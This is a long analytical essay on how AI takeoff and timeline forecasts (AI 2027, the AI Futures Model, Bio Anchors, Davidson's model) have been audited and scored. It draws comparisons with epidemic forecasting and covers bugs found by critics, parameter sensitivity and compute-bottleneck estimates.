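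Google Research notes that this first test used past data. From November 2025, its team submitted flu forecasts before the outcomes were known. It also made live forecasts for COVID-19 and RSV, another respiratory virus. Over the 2025–26 season, an ensemble of the AI-written models consistently matched or beat the CDC's ensembles for all three diseases.

The successful programs used a variety of methods, so ERA's results don't favour either simple or detailed models. They show the value of trying a huge number of models and keeping those that score well, which is possible because epidemics produce new outcomes every week. A similar system could search for better models of next quarter's AI benchmarks, although with so few data points it might easily overfit.

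### Where epidemics differ from takeoff

Four weeks of an Ebola epidemic is about two generations of infection. If it takes six months to train and deploy a new AI, two generations of AI take a year. Measured in generations, a one-year AI forecast is comparable to those in the Ebola contest, while a five-year forecast covers ten generations. The 20-week COVID-19 forecasts, and the scenarios that new variants made outdated after 22 weeks, suggest that any kind of model would forecast poorly that far ahead.

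Epidemic modellers also gain experience from many scored forecasts, which nobody can do with takeoffs. Each model in the COVID-19 comparison could make up to 17,006 scored forecasts. These aren't independent, since neighbouring states and successive weeks tend to produce the same errors, but they cover several waves. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* found that teams with more years in the contest tended to be more accurate.

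Forecasts can also change what people do. In September 2014 the CDC projected 1.4 million Ebola cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone by the following January if nobody acted. Viboud and colleagues credit early projections like this one with helping to prompt the response that ended the epidemic. West Africa had just over 28,000 cases in the end, but that doesn't show the projection was wrong, because people did act. In *Inherently high uncertainty in predicting the time evolution of epidemics*, Park, Kim and Lee (2021) found that adding even a modest behavioural response to an SEIR-type model delayed the peak by up to 50%.

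Epidemic modellers can at least expect fear to slow the spread of disease. A forecast of a fast AI takeoff could lead governments to restrict chips or investors to buy more of them, so a modeller can't be sure whether the forecast would slow the takeoff or speed it up.

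## Sensitivity tests and code audits of AI takeoff models

Anyone with a takeoff model's code can test the model now, even though its forecast can't be scored until a takeoff happens. They can run a sensitivity analysis, or check that the program does the calculation its documentation describes. Critics who did this to the main AI forecasting models found programming mistakes, hidden assumptions and a component that had no effect on the answer, and some of the worst faults were in the simplest parts.

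### A curve that reaches infinity in 45 months

*AI 2027* came with a model that forecast when an AI company would have a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, titotal (2025), a pseudonymous computational physicist, went through the model's roughly 300 lines of code.

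One of the model's two methods extended METR's time horizon at 80% reliability, starting from 15 minutes in April 2025 with a doubling time of 4.5 months. The forecasters gave roughly 40% probability to exponential growth and about the same to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. They described this rule only in words, so titotal worked out the equation. If the first doubling takes $T_0$ and each later one is shorter by a fraction $\alpha$, then $n$ doublings take

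$$t_n = T_0\left[1+(1-\alpha)+\dots+(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right] = T_0\,\frac{1-(1-\alpha)^n}{\alpha}.$$

As $n$ grows, $(1-\alpha)^n$ shrinks towards zero. Even an infinite number of doublings therefore takes only $T_0/\alpha$, which is 4.5/0.1 = 45 months. Solving for the time horizon gives

$$H(t) = H_0\left(1-\frac{\alpha t}{T_0}\right)^{\ln 2/\ln(1-\alpha)}.$$

On this curve, the horizon reaches about five working years at 36 months and more than nine million working years at 44 months. It becomes infinite around January 2029. For any later date, the formula gives a complex number, which is meaningless as a length of time.

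The starting horizon $H_0$ doesn't affect the 45 months. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about ten years, which is 16 doublings from 15 minutes and takes 37 months on this curve. If AI had instead started at 15 nanoseconds, a horizon 60 billion times shorter, it would need 36 more doublings but would still take just under 45 months, only eight months longer. When a Reddit user tried this starting horizon in the team's own simulation, the median arrival date moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still the middle of 2026.

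Lifland and Kokotajlo (2025), in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, answered that this test changes only one of two linked inputs. They think doublings get easier because AI becomes more capable, so the doubling time should depend on the horizon, not the date. A shorter starting horizon should therefore come with a longer initial doubling time, so that the horizon is doubling every 4.5 months when it reaches 15 minutes. Starting from 15 nanoseconds, the first doubling would then take more than 16 years, and the horizon would take 163 years to become infinite.

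This is a good answer to the nanosecond test, but it adds no support for the 45-month limit. The forecasters gave the doubling time an 80% range of 2.5 to 9 months, yet they set $\alpha$ to exactly 10% in every superexponential run. At 5% the limit would be 90 months, and at 15% it would be 30. Their Monte Carlo simulation therefore left out the uncertainty in one of the inputs that mattered most. A May 2025 update by Lifland let $\alpha$ vary.

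Lifland later estimated the relative difficulty of different doublings without looking at what the answers implied for $\alpha$. Comparing tasks of a few hours with tasks of a few weeks gave an $\alpha$ of about 7%, and comparing weeks with years gave about 30%, so by Lifland's own estimates no single value fits the whole curve. The AI Futures Project still kept the formula for its next model, with a median $\alpha$ of 8%, because Lifland couldn't find a better one that was about as simple.

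### Whether the trend should bend upwards

The forecasters had argued that companies were releasing AIs sooner after finishing them, and that correcting for this would make growth look more superexponential. But titotal pointed out that the correction goes the other way. If an older AI was released seven months after it was finished and a newer one after only one month, then the companies finished them six months further apart than the release dates suggest, so real progress was slower than it looked. Lifland agreed to drop the argument.

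A better argument starts from METR's definition of a time horizon, which measures tasks by how long they take people. An AI that succeeded at 80% or more of coding tasks of every length would have an infinite 80% horizon. If companies can build such an AI with a finite amount of effective compute, the horizon must start growing faster than exponentially before they do. Lifland and Kokotajlo add that very long tasks mostly require the same few skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so an AI that learns those skills could improve at many long tasks at once.

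Here titotal remains unconvinced that horizons should go to infinity. I think the definition favours Lifland and Kokotajlo, but it shows only that the curve must eventually bend away from an exponential. They admit that growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before the end, and a forecast for the next few years depends on when the bend begins.

### Two curves through eleven points

Past data couldn't settle the shape of the curve, because METR's series then had only 11 points. To show this, titotal fitted two three-parameter curves to them. The best fit for the superexponential curve from *AI 2027* had a starting horizon of 9.5 minutes, a first doubling time of 4.6 months and an $\alpha$ of 8.4%. The other curve, which titotal called "quadexp", also speeds up but never reaches infinity. The two fit the data about equally well, but by 2030 the first gives an infinite time horizon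 and the second gives a few months.

Even three parameters were too many to identify here, a problem usually associated with models that have dozens. METR's own researchers had declined to fit anything more complicated than an exponential.

Titotal drew six curves, some of which fit only if one has a reason to ignore part of the data. Someone who thinks progress permanently sped up in 2024 can discard the earlier points and predict a superhuman coder between 2027 and 2029. METR's long-run trend gives 2031 if the required horizon is six weeks and 2035 if it is ten years. On a logistic curve, which levels off, a superhuman coder may never arrive. Lifland and Kokotajlo liked this part of the critique and said they relied more on their conceptual arguments than on the recent speed-up in the data.

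### Running the model backwards

A backcast runs a model's equations into the past to see whether they give sensible values there. It is a weaker test than a backtest, but it takes little work and can reveal obvious mistakes.

The model represented AI's help with research by a factor that multiplied the speed of algorithmic progress. In Lifland's median case, it rose from 1.1 at the start to 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrived. If $x$ is the fraction of the required progress that AI companies have made so far, the code calculated

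$$v(x) = 1.1\left(\frac{8.5}{1.1}\right)^x.$$

At the halfway point, the factor is 3.06. Before the start, when $x$ is negative, it soon falls below 1, which would mean that AI had been slowing research down. The backcast implied that progress in early 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, but one of the forecasters had written in the same document that AI assistants had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3% to 30%.

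The equation itself seemed unjustified to titotal. Lifland and Kokotajlo traced the problem to a bug. Lifland had meant to make the excess over 1 grow at a constant rate, from 0.1 to 7.5:

$$v(x) = 1 + 0.1 \times 75^x.$$

This version gives 1.87 at the halfway point and never falls below 1. The correction delayed the median forecast by nine months. Before looking at the new backcast, the team collected six people's estimates of how much past AIs had sped up research. The corrected curve was roughly consistent with those estimates.

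The correction also improved the superexponential version's match with past time horizons from bad to good, which Lifland and Kokotajlo attributed largely to luck because they hadn't run this test before publishing. It worsened the exponential version's match for the three earliest AIs. That version's doubling time had always been too short for those years, but the false slowdown caused by the bug had hidden the problem. As with the climate projections of the 1970s, two errors had cancelled to produce a good match with the past.

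Another critic, Peter Johnson, found further problems, and the team paid each critic \$500. Correcting the problems both critics had found, along with a few smaller ones, moved the median with Lifland's inputs from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. Lifland and Kokotajlo describe revisions like this as normal in a young field, and 30% is still high enough to take seriously. But the original median was only 28 months away, so the corrections almost doubled the predicted wait.

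The forecast's best-known graph showed the time horizon's future path, and two members of the team that published it later noted that new AIs were landing on the curve. But no run of the model had produced that curve, as Lifland confirmed to titotal. Months later the team found a bug in the curve's code, which had made each doubling of the horizon's logarithm 15% easier, instead of each doubling of the horizon itself. The mistaken curve rose faster during 2025 than the model's typical run, so Lifland and Kokotajlo argue that a correct graph would have made the new AIs look like stronger evidence for short timelines. That may be true, but people were still checking the forecast against a curve that the model had not produced.

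### The benchmark fit that the code never used

The forecasters preferred their other method, which titotal thought was in many ways worse. It began by fitting a logistic curve to past scores on RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks, to predict when AI would match the best human. Data from the early part of such a curve barely constrain its ceiling. When titotal estimated the ceiling from the data, the fit implied that AI had already nearly reached it. Lifland reasonably replied that this couldn't be right, because reference solutions scored about twice as high.

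The forecasters instead assumed a ceiling of 2.0. They put the best human's score at 1.5, and reported that changing the ceiling by 0.25 moved the date by only about half a year. But every ceiling they tried was well above 1.5, and with a ceiling of 1.4, AI would never match the best human.

None of this reached the final forecast. The code contained no calculation based on RE-Bench scores. Each forecaster entered a range of dates by hand instead:

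| Source of the date | 80% range for matching the best human |
|---|---|
| Logistic fit in the write-up | Early 2026 to early 2027 |
| Lifland's input to the code | September 2025 to January 2031 |
| The other main forecaster's input | August 2025 to November 2026 |

At first titotal accused the team of leaving these inputs out of the write-up, then found them in a table and apologised. Lifland and Kokotajlo said the fit had informed the dates, and that Lifland had widened the range because the fit seemed too certain. That is a sensible reason to adjust a forecast, but a reader who saw the fitted curve could easily think the data had determined the date. The team clarified the text, largely agreed the RE-Bench step had no point, and left it out of their next model.

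### Harder tasks that made early automation easier

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model uses estimates of the effective compute needed to train AI that can do each share of cognitive tasks. Users enter the requirement for 100% of tasks, $M$, and the gap, $G$, which is the ratio of $M$ to the requirement for 20%. The published code calculates all the other requirements from these two numbers, using $u = G^{1/7}$.

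Suppose a user learns that the hardest tasks need a thousand times more compute than expected, but learns nothing new about the easiest 20%. To represent this, the user raises $M$ from $10^{36}$ to $10^{39}$ operations and $G$ from $10^4$ to $10^7$:

| Share of tasks | Formula | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $M$ | $10^{36}$ | $10^{39}$ | 1,000 times harder |
| 50% | $M/u^4$ | $5.2\times10^{33}$ | $10^{35}$ | 19 times harder |
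| 20% | $M/u^7$ | $10^{32}$ | $10^{32}$ | None |
| 10% | $M/u^{8.5}$ | $1.4\times10^{31}$ | $3.2\times10^{30}$ | 4 times easier |
| 5% | $M/u^{9.5}$ | $3.7\times10^{30}$ | $3.2\times10^{29}$ | 12 times easier |

The bottom rows change because all the levels lie on one curve, so stretching the curve above 20% also stretches it below 20%. The requirement for 5% is the requirement for 20% divided by $G^{2.5/7}$, so multiplying $G$ by 1,000 divides the 5% requirement by about 12.

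This affects the forecast because, in the model, investors start spending much more on AI once it can do 6% of tasks. With the new numbers, AI reaches that point about two and a half years sooner, so evidence that full automation is harder than expected makes the model's investment boom start earlier.

Davidson links the levels because if tasks are spread out above 20%, they may well be spread out below it too. But the code turns that possibility into a fixed rule. This rule also conflicts with Davidson's own report, which expected the gap between about 1% and 20% to be at least roughly as big as the gap between 20% and 100%. With the original settings, the upper gap is 10,000-fold, while the code puts even the easiest tasks only 100-fold below the 20% level.

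One fix is to set the lower requirements as fixed fractions of the 20% requirement. Making the final tasks harder then doesn't move the early milestones, and takeoff lasts 11 years instead of 8.6. This version needs extra parameters for the fractions, so the fault here came from having too few.

A related problem affects Davidson's general conclusion that, for a given difficulty of full automation, a slower takeoff means full automation arrives earlier. In the model, this follows from raising $G$ alone, which makes the earlier stages easier. But whatever slows takeoff in reality might also make it harder for AI to substitute for people in research. If the user raises $G$ to $10^7$, makes that substitution harder, and stops companies from making up for less training by running AI for longer, full automation can arrive later. Changing one input at a time shows how the model behaves, but it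 predicts the real effect only if the other inputs would stay the same.

Wrong parameter values distorted the model's forecast more than its curve did. According to Lifland and Kokotajlo, correcting errors in some of the key parameters would move the model's median date for transformative AI from around 2040 to around 2030.

### One parameter worth 21 years

The AI Futures Model, which replaced the *AI 2027* model, has a "doubling difficulty growth factor" equal to $1-\alpha$. A value of 1 means that all doublings of the time horizon are equally hard, and a value of 0.9 means that each takes 10% less effective compute than the last. In the analysis Kwa wrote for METR, changing this parameter could move the arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

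The forecast depends heavily on how much shorter each doubling is than the last. Suppose the Automated Coder is 18 doublings away and the next doubling takes six months. If all the doublings take equally long, the wait is nine years. If each is 8% shorter than the last, the wait is just under five years, and if each is 15% shorter, it is just over three. The real model produces a wider range of forecasts, partly because it measures difficulty in effective compute. Computing power grows more slowly after about 2030, so a doubling that needs the same effective compute takes longer.

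Kwa thinks time horizons are too poorly defined to determine this parameter, and would prefer to measure coding uplift directly. The AI Futures Project moved in that direction in August 2026 by giving uplift more weight than time horizons or revenue. Lifland had doubted that uplift data would narrow the forecast much, because there was so little of it. If the forecast narrows more than the new data justify, replacing the time horizon just hides the uncertainty.

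Kwa tested the simpler eight-parameter model by setting each parameter in turn to a series of values, drawing the others at random, and recording the median year in which AI could do 99% of AI research. Software difficulty $\beta$ and automation velocity $v$ mattered most. With $\beta$ at 0.9, near the top of its range, the median was still 2034. Slow automation alone delayed the median beyond 2036 only if going from 50% to 73% automation required more than a 37-fold gain in efficiency. Kwa concluded that delaying it past 2036 would take both slow automation and a high $\beta$.

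The date looks robust in this test, but the test covers one set of equations and treats the parameters as independent. Economists often expect bottlenecks between tasks to matter a great deal, but one reader who added them found a delay of only about two years. The shape of the automation curve and the growth of computing power mattered much more. Kwa chose a logistic curve because it is the simplest curve that stays between 0 and 1, and because it matches the intuition that each step in capability should automate a constant share of the remaining work.

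### Whether compute can hold back AI researchers

Some choices of equation can reverse a model's answer. Suppose AI did all the research but a company's supply of chips stayed the same. Whether progress would keep accelerating depends on whether better thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to find out whether it can, using the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

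They start from the equation

$$\dot A = \theta A^{\phi} F(K,L)^{\lambda},$$

where $A$ is the quality of algorithms and $F$ is research effort, which combines research compute $K$ with labour $L$. The exponent $\phi$ sets how existing progress affects further progress, $\lambda$ sets how much extra effort helps, and $\theta$ is a constant. The key number is the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. If it is above 1, labour can make up for scarce compute. If it is below 1, fixed compute puts a ceiling on research effort however many AI researchers there are.

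The condition for an explosion depends on $\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is above 1, an explosion requires $\phi+\lambda>1$, which Whitfill and Wu consider possible. If $\sigma$ is below 1, it requires $\phi>1$. But then a fixed number of human researchers could have caused an explosion without AI, which they find fairly implausible.

The estimate of $\sigma$ is based on how companies responded to prices. Wages rose while computing power got cheaper, so if labor and compute are good substitutes, companies should have shifted strongly towards compute. With 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, this method gave a $\sigma$ of 2.58.

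However, as AIs get bigger, a useful experiment may need more compute too. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, in which research depends on how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of a leading AI. This version gave an estimate of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

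If compute and labour have equal weight and labour increases 100-fold while compute stays fixed, research effort rises about 35-fold when $\sigma$ is 2.58 and not at all when it is zero. The AI Futures Model's $\rho$ of −0.15 is equivalent to a $\sigma$ of 0.87, which gives a rise of nearly sevenfold. All three results use the same CES formula, so they differ only because of $\sigma$, which the data can't yet determine.

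The split between the two versions mostly survived changes to the sample and method:

| Test | $\sigma$ if total compute matters | $\sigma$ if large experiments matter |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Only 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Excluding 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for other influences | 2.77 | 0.13 |

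Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar in every case, but the test with different compute prices is an exception, since its estimate of 0.89 is on the other side of 1. The estimate is close enough to 1 that the true value could be on either side, but it means the case for substitution depends on how one prices chips.

A more serious problem is that Whitfill and Wu couldn't observe research compute. They assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second version, the number of experiments is research compute divided by training compute, multiplied by a constant, so this assumption gives every company the same number of experiments in every year. They warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the regression, which probably helps to explain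 why the equation fits so closely ($R^2 = 0.98$). I would treat neither estimate as evidence for a particular value, but comparing them is useful because it shows that two reasonable descriptions of the same research give opposite answers.

The question was still open a year later, when Whitfill and Wu co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which lists experimental compute as one of several possible bottlenecks. The paper roughly calculates that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. It estimates that the gain per point since coding agents appeared is about 9%, and rising. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how they divide research spending among staff, data and different uses of compute. Those figures would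 replace the assumption of a constant third.

Forecasters can also leave out the bottleneck, as Tadepalli explicitly does. That paper's 49% chance of an explosion is therefore based on the assumption that a shortage of compute for experiments or training won't stop it.

### When added detail removed a bias

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added retraining time to its model. This delay matters a great deal when the model predicts a takeoff lasting months, though it may hardly matter when progress is slow.

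Suppose, for example, that each doubling on the 45-month curve needs a new training run that takes at least two months. The first eight doublings are already slower than that, so they follow the original schedule and together take about 26 months. After that, every doubling takes two months and growth is exponential. At month 45, when the original curve reaches infinity, the time horizon is about 26 working years.

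Retraining time is a detail worth adding to a takeoff model, because companies can't skip retraining and forecasters knew in advance that it would slow takeoff. Forecasters also have a better idea of how long training takes than of, say, a superhuman AI's research taste.

The August update also corrected a simplification in the old code, which treated the current pace of progress as the pace people would achieve without AI. That was roughly true when AI gave little help. As AI began to speed up research, the model counted that help twice, once in the current pace and again in its forecast of automation, so it predicted the Automated Coder too early. A simplification that is harmless one year can bias forecasts later, even if the code doesn't change.

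Adding the training delay doesn't necessarily make the whole forecast more accurate, because the model still leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips, which would speed takeoff up. Lifland allows for this by manually shortening the model's takeoff. Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, also caps its length in some runs, but in a quarter of them he sets a minimum of six months in case other delays are missing. Both forecasters are guessing at the size of these adjustments, which allow for remaining errors in both directions.

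### Complexity or poor checking

Poor checking caused the mistake in the research speed-up. The faulty formula has two endpoints and would fit in a very small model, and a graph of its past values would have exposed the error. Lifland and Kokotajlo say they would have found and fixed the bug if they had run the backcast. Their next model starts its simulations in 2012, so users can compare the early years of every run with history.

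Leaving AI's effect on research speed out of the model would have been a poor way to avoid the bug. In Lifland's version of the benchmark method, titotal found that removing this effect made the median four years later. The bug moved the time-horizon method's forecast by nine months. The methods differ, so the comparison is rough, but if AI does speed up research, leaving that out could easily make a forecast less accurate than modelling it imperfectly would.

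The infinite time horizon and the Full Takeoff Model's odd early milestones came from rigid equations with few parameters. More flexible curves could fix both, but the data wouldn't determine their extra parameters either.

Complexity is more to blame in the benchmark method, which started with a time-horizon forecast and added further steps whose lengths the forecasters guessed. One guess assumed that the horizon would be doubling every three months at that stage, but in the superexponential version of the same model it was by then doubling in little more than one month. Lifland and Kokotajlo accept that the two may be inconsistent. A model with a single estimate of the doubling time couldn't have this inconsistency.

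According to titotal, every complication in a model needs to be justified, especially when data are sparse and noisy. Lifland and Kokotajlo also prefer simplicity, other things being equal. But they say that if they left out an important influence, they would have to adjust the forecast for it by intuition, while including it lets other people see the adjustment. This is a strong argument for including the research feedback, which moved the forecast date by years. It doesn't justify the RE-Bench fit, because the intuitive adjustment was the only part of it that entered the code.

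Making an assumption visible helps only if somebody looks at it. Hundreds of people reviewed all or part of *AI 2027* before publication, and the speed-up bug still got through. Lifland's update then added equations for the research workforce and the stock of past research, most of them without a written explanation at the time. Having already spent weeks on the simpler version, titotal decided not to audit the new one.

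## How AI forecasts from simple and detailed models have fared

AI hasn't yet reached the milestones that timeline models predict, let alone gone through a takeoff, so people can check only the models' inputs, such as growth in computing power, and intermediate measures such as time horizons, benchmark scores and revenue. A forecaster could get all of these right and still be badly wrong about takeoff.

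AI automated too little research before 2025 for a backtest to be feasible, as Kwa's equation for METR shows. With mid-range inputs, automating 10% of research tasks raises research output by about 2%, while growth in computing power raises it by about 90% in a year. A version of the model without automation would fit the years before 2025 almost as well, so a good fit wouldn't be evidence that automation feeds back into research. Kwa estimates that AI could do between a quarter and a half of research tasks in January 2026, but even then the gain in research output was only 6% to 16%.

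### Bio Anchors six years on

Cotra's 2020 model gave a median date of 2053. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that its riskiest premises held up. AI did improve mainly because companies trained it with more computing power, effective compute remained a workable measure of progress, and Cotra's forecasts of spending and chip prices were close. The model went wrong on how fast effective compute would grow. John Crox compared its growth rates in 2025 with data from Epoch AI:

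| Yearly growth | Cotra's forecast | Epoch AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Computing power for training | About 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

The essay puts the distance AI had to cover at about twelve orders of magnitude, which takes 22 years at a constant 3.6-fold increase a year. Correcting only the algorithmic figure shortens this to 13 years, and correcting both figures shortens it to 12. (The real model is more complicated, so its dates differ.) Algorithmic progress therefore explains most of the error. Part of the rest came from a detail Cotra left out, the possibility that companies would train each AI for longer.

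Cotra's adjustment made the algorithmic error worse. The image-recognition study behind the estimate found that the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months, a 1.7-fold improvement each year. Cotra lowered this rate, reasoning that progress might be slower towards something as broad as transformative AI than on a well-defined benchmark. Later research suggested that progress was instead faster at the frontier, because researchers had already found most of the savings on the old, easy benchmark. Using the study's figure unadjusted would have cut the 22 years to 18.

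The forecast was also too confident, giving less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the typical median forecast today. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had pointed out that the model used single fixed values for core quantities such as algorithmic progress. Using ranges instead would have widened the forecast without adding any new mechanism.

Yudkowsky argued in 2021 that nobody could work out how much computation AI needs by studying brains or evolution, and that a new way of building AI could make the calculation irrelevant. He also expected AI before the 2050s, because researchers would probably find better methods first if existing ones were going to take that long.

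In 2026, people were still arguing about whether one number was wrong or the whole method was. In support of the first view, the essay notes that the median moved from 2043 to 2030 when Crox put the newer growth rates into Davidson's model, which adds AI's help with research to Cotra's approach. The new paradigm Yudkowsky expected also hadn't arrived, though he was right about the direction.

A critic replied that multiplying rough guesses works only if each is accurate to within a factor of two or so, and that nobody could claim such accuracy for the computation a transformative AI needs. More than 90% of the computation in the evolution-based estimate came from nematode worms. The essay's defence is that the extreme estimates cancel out, but the critic thought that a method producing such extremes gave little reason to trust the middle estimates either. The critic also thought that having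 AIs think for longer before answering was the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind, since it improved them without much more training. Another reader thought this mattered less, because long thinking soon costs more than hiring a person.

Crox's rerun shows that the growth rate accounts for the late date, but it doesn't validate the brain-based requirement. The rerun gives 2030, which matches current opinion, but that opinion may be wrong. Yudkowsky's claim was also much easier to get right than a specific date, because any year well before 2050 would have made it correct.

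The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's model had many parts but depended on one or two numbers, and that she had spent her effort on the others. Of the objections to her model, this one has held up best. A simpler model with the same figure for algorithmic progress would also have been wrong.

### Earlier forecasts from the brain

Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg had earlier used simpler versions of Cotra's method. They estimated how many operations a second the human brain performs and when computers would match it. In 1988 Moravec predicted human-level AI by 2010, then in 1999 he revised this to 2040. Around 2000, Kurzweil and Legg each predicted the late 2020s.

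The AI Futures Project thinks these forecasts have held up surprisingly well for their age. Two of them are closer to today's typical forecasts than Cotra's was, although Cotra wrote twenty years later and modelled the cost of training. But the same basic method produced forecasts of 2010, 2040 and the late 2020s, and the 2010 forecast has already failed. Successful forecasts are easy to pick out afterwards, and the late-2020s ones haven't come true yet.

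### How the AI Futures Project's dates moved

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, depicts a takeoff in 2027. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo still thought 2027 the most likely year, but his median had already moved to 2028, and other team members had later medians. The piece suggests reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast outcome.

In December 2025 the group replaced the model behind the scenario with the AI Futures Model, which put full automation of coding 3 to 5 years later. With Lifland's median inputs, the old model gave January 2027 if time horizons grew superexponentially and September 2028 if they grew exponentially. The new one gave December 2031. The group broke down the larger of these shifts roughly as follows:

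| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| Less help from AI before coding is fully automated | 2 years |
| New parameter estimates, mostly for time horizons | 1 year |
| Slower growth in chips and staff | 1 year |
| Experiments that need computing power | 1 year |

Only about 0.6 years of this came from time horizons growing more slowly than the group had expected. Most of the rest came from rethinking the model. For example, in the old equations, if AI doubled the speed of software research, software would improve twice as fast forever, whereas in the new ones further improvements become harder to find.

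Some news coverage treated the change in the model as a change of mind by the forecasters who built it. They published a clarification in January 2026, and according to Longterm Wiki's summary, their own median forecasts had moved gradually.

New data then moved the dates earlier. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his from 5.5 to 4.5, because METR's revised task set and newly tested AIs both pointed to faster growth.

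Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the horizon doubles every four months, that change alone moves his forecast about six months earlier. The new figure was a guess, so even this "data" update was partly judgement.

The August update moved the dates only slightly earlier, but the forecasters changed their minds much more in November. Kokotajlo had previously given a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. Now Lifland and colleagues all thought it would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed AI down. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028.

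This pattern raises doubts about the rebuilt model, although large reversals don't prove bad forecasting, since good forecasters should change their minds when they get surprising evidence. The rebuild's biggest single change was to reduce how much AI would help with research before coding was fully automated, but the November evidence suggested that AI was already helping more than the model predicted. The added difficulties may well be real, but including them could still have made the near-term forecast worse if the old model's excessive optimism had been offsetting something else it lacked.

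### Grading *AI 2027*

A detailed scenario makes many predictions that people can check. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's forecasters estimated that, overall, real progress was moving at about 65% of the speed in the scenario.

Revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario's prediction, with OpenAI making about \$20 billion a year against a predicted \$18 billion. Coding benchmarks were well behind. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. The estimated effect of AI on research was also behind, mainly because the forecasters decided they had overestimated its starting level.

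The grade depends on how the predictions are combined. Averaging by category gives 0.58 to 0.66, but averaging the 15 individual predictions gives 0.75, and their median is 0.84. Seven of the 15 concern computing power, which grew mostly as predicted, so counting each prediction equally gives a flattering result.

The time-horizon grade depends on which curve is used as the prediction. METR's 80% horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as a central run of the old model, chosen from runs that matched the scenario's speed, but 0.66 times as fast as the incorrectly drawn curve on the published graph.

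Readers in 2025 had only that graph. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported that GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. One reader replied that this looked like strong evidence against superexponential growth, because the graph showed four hours by the end of the year. The reader interpreted the graph fairly, but comparing GPT-5's result with it didn't test the model.

By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had raised the grade to between 0.7 and 0.9. The update used new data but also dropped some old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark predictions that had gone badly. The rise therefore overstates how much the scenario caught up, though we can't tell by how much without regrading the full set.

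The forecasters also use the grade as a crude timeline model by stretching the rest of the scenario. At a grade of 0.65, a takeoff that filled 2027 in the story would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. When they used the AI Futures Model to allow for slower growth in chips and staff, the projected takeoff ran from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

The scenario's makers expected real progress to be slower than the scenario, because their median forecasts were later than its dates. A grade below 1 is therefore weaker evidence against their forecasts than against the scenario. It is also no test of the most important part of the scenario, in which AI research speeds up dramatically after coding is automated.

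### METR's trend line against later measurements

The simple trend line is easier to score. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time of METR's 50% horizon at about 210 days historically and 135 days so far that year. There had been reasonable arguments that the horizon would rise much faster, to perhaps eight hours by that month, because companies were greatly expanding training that rewards AIs for completing tasks. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. Over that period, extending the trend worked better than predicting a jump from the expansion in training.

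Six months later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5's horizon on METR's revised task set was about three and a half hours, so the historical trend implied roughly 6.4 hours for Opus 4.6 and the 2025 trend implied 9. METR measured about 12 hours. Both forecasts were below that estimate but within its 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, so the measurement is too imprecise to show which trend is right.

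In January 2026, the long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, had deliberately forecast above the trend, with a median of 24 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. By early March, Opus 4.6 made even that forecast seem much too conservative.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much the trend depends on METR's methods by allowing for uncertainty in how long tasks take people, including attempts that failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were less reliable. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3, which moves a forecast by about five months at a doubling time of 131 days. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR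 used more skilled people to time its harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check.

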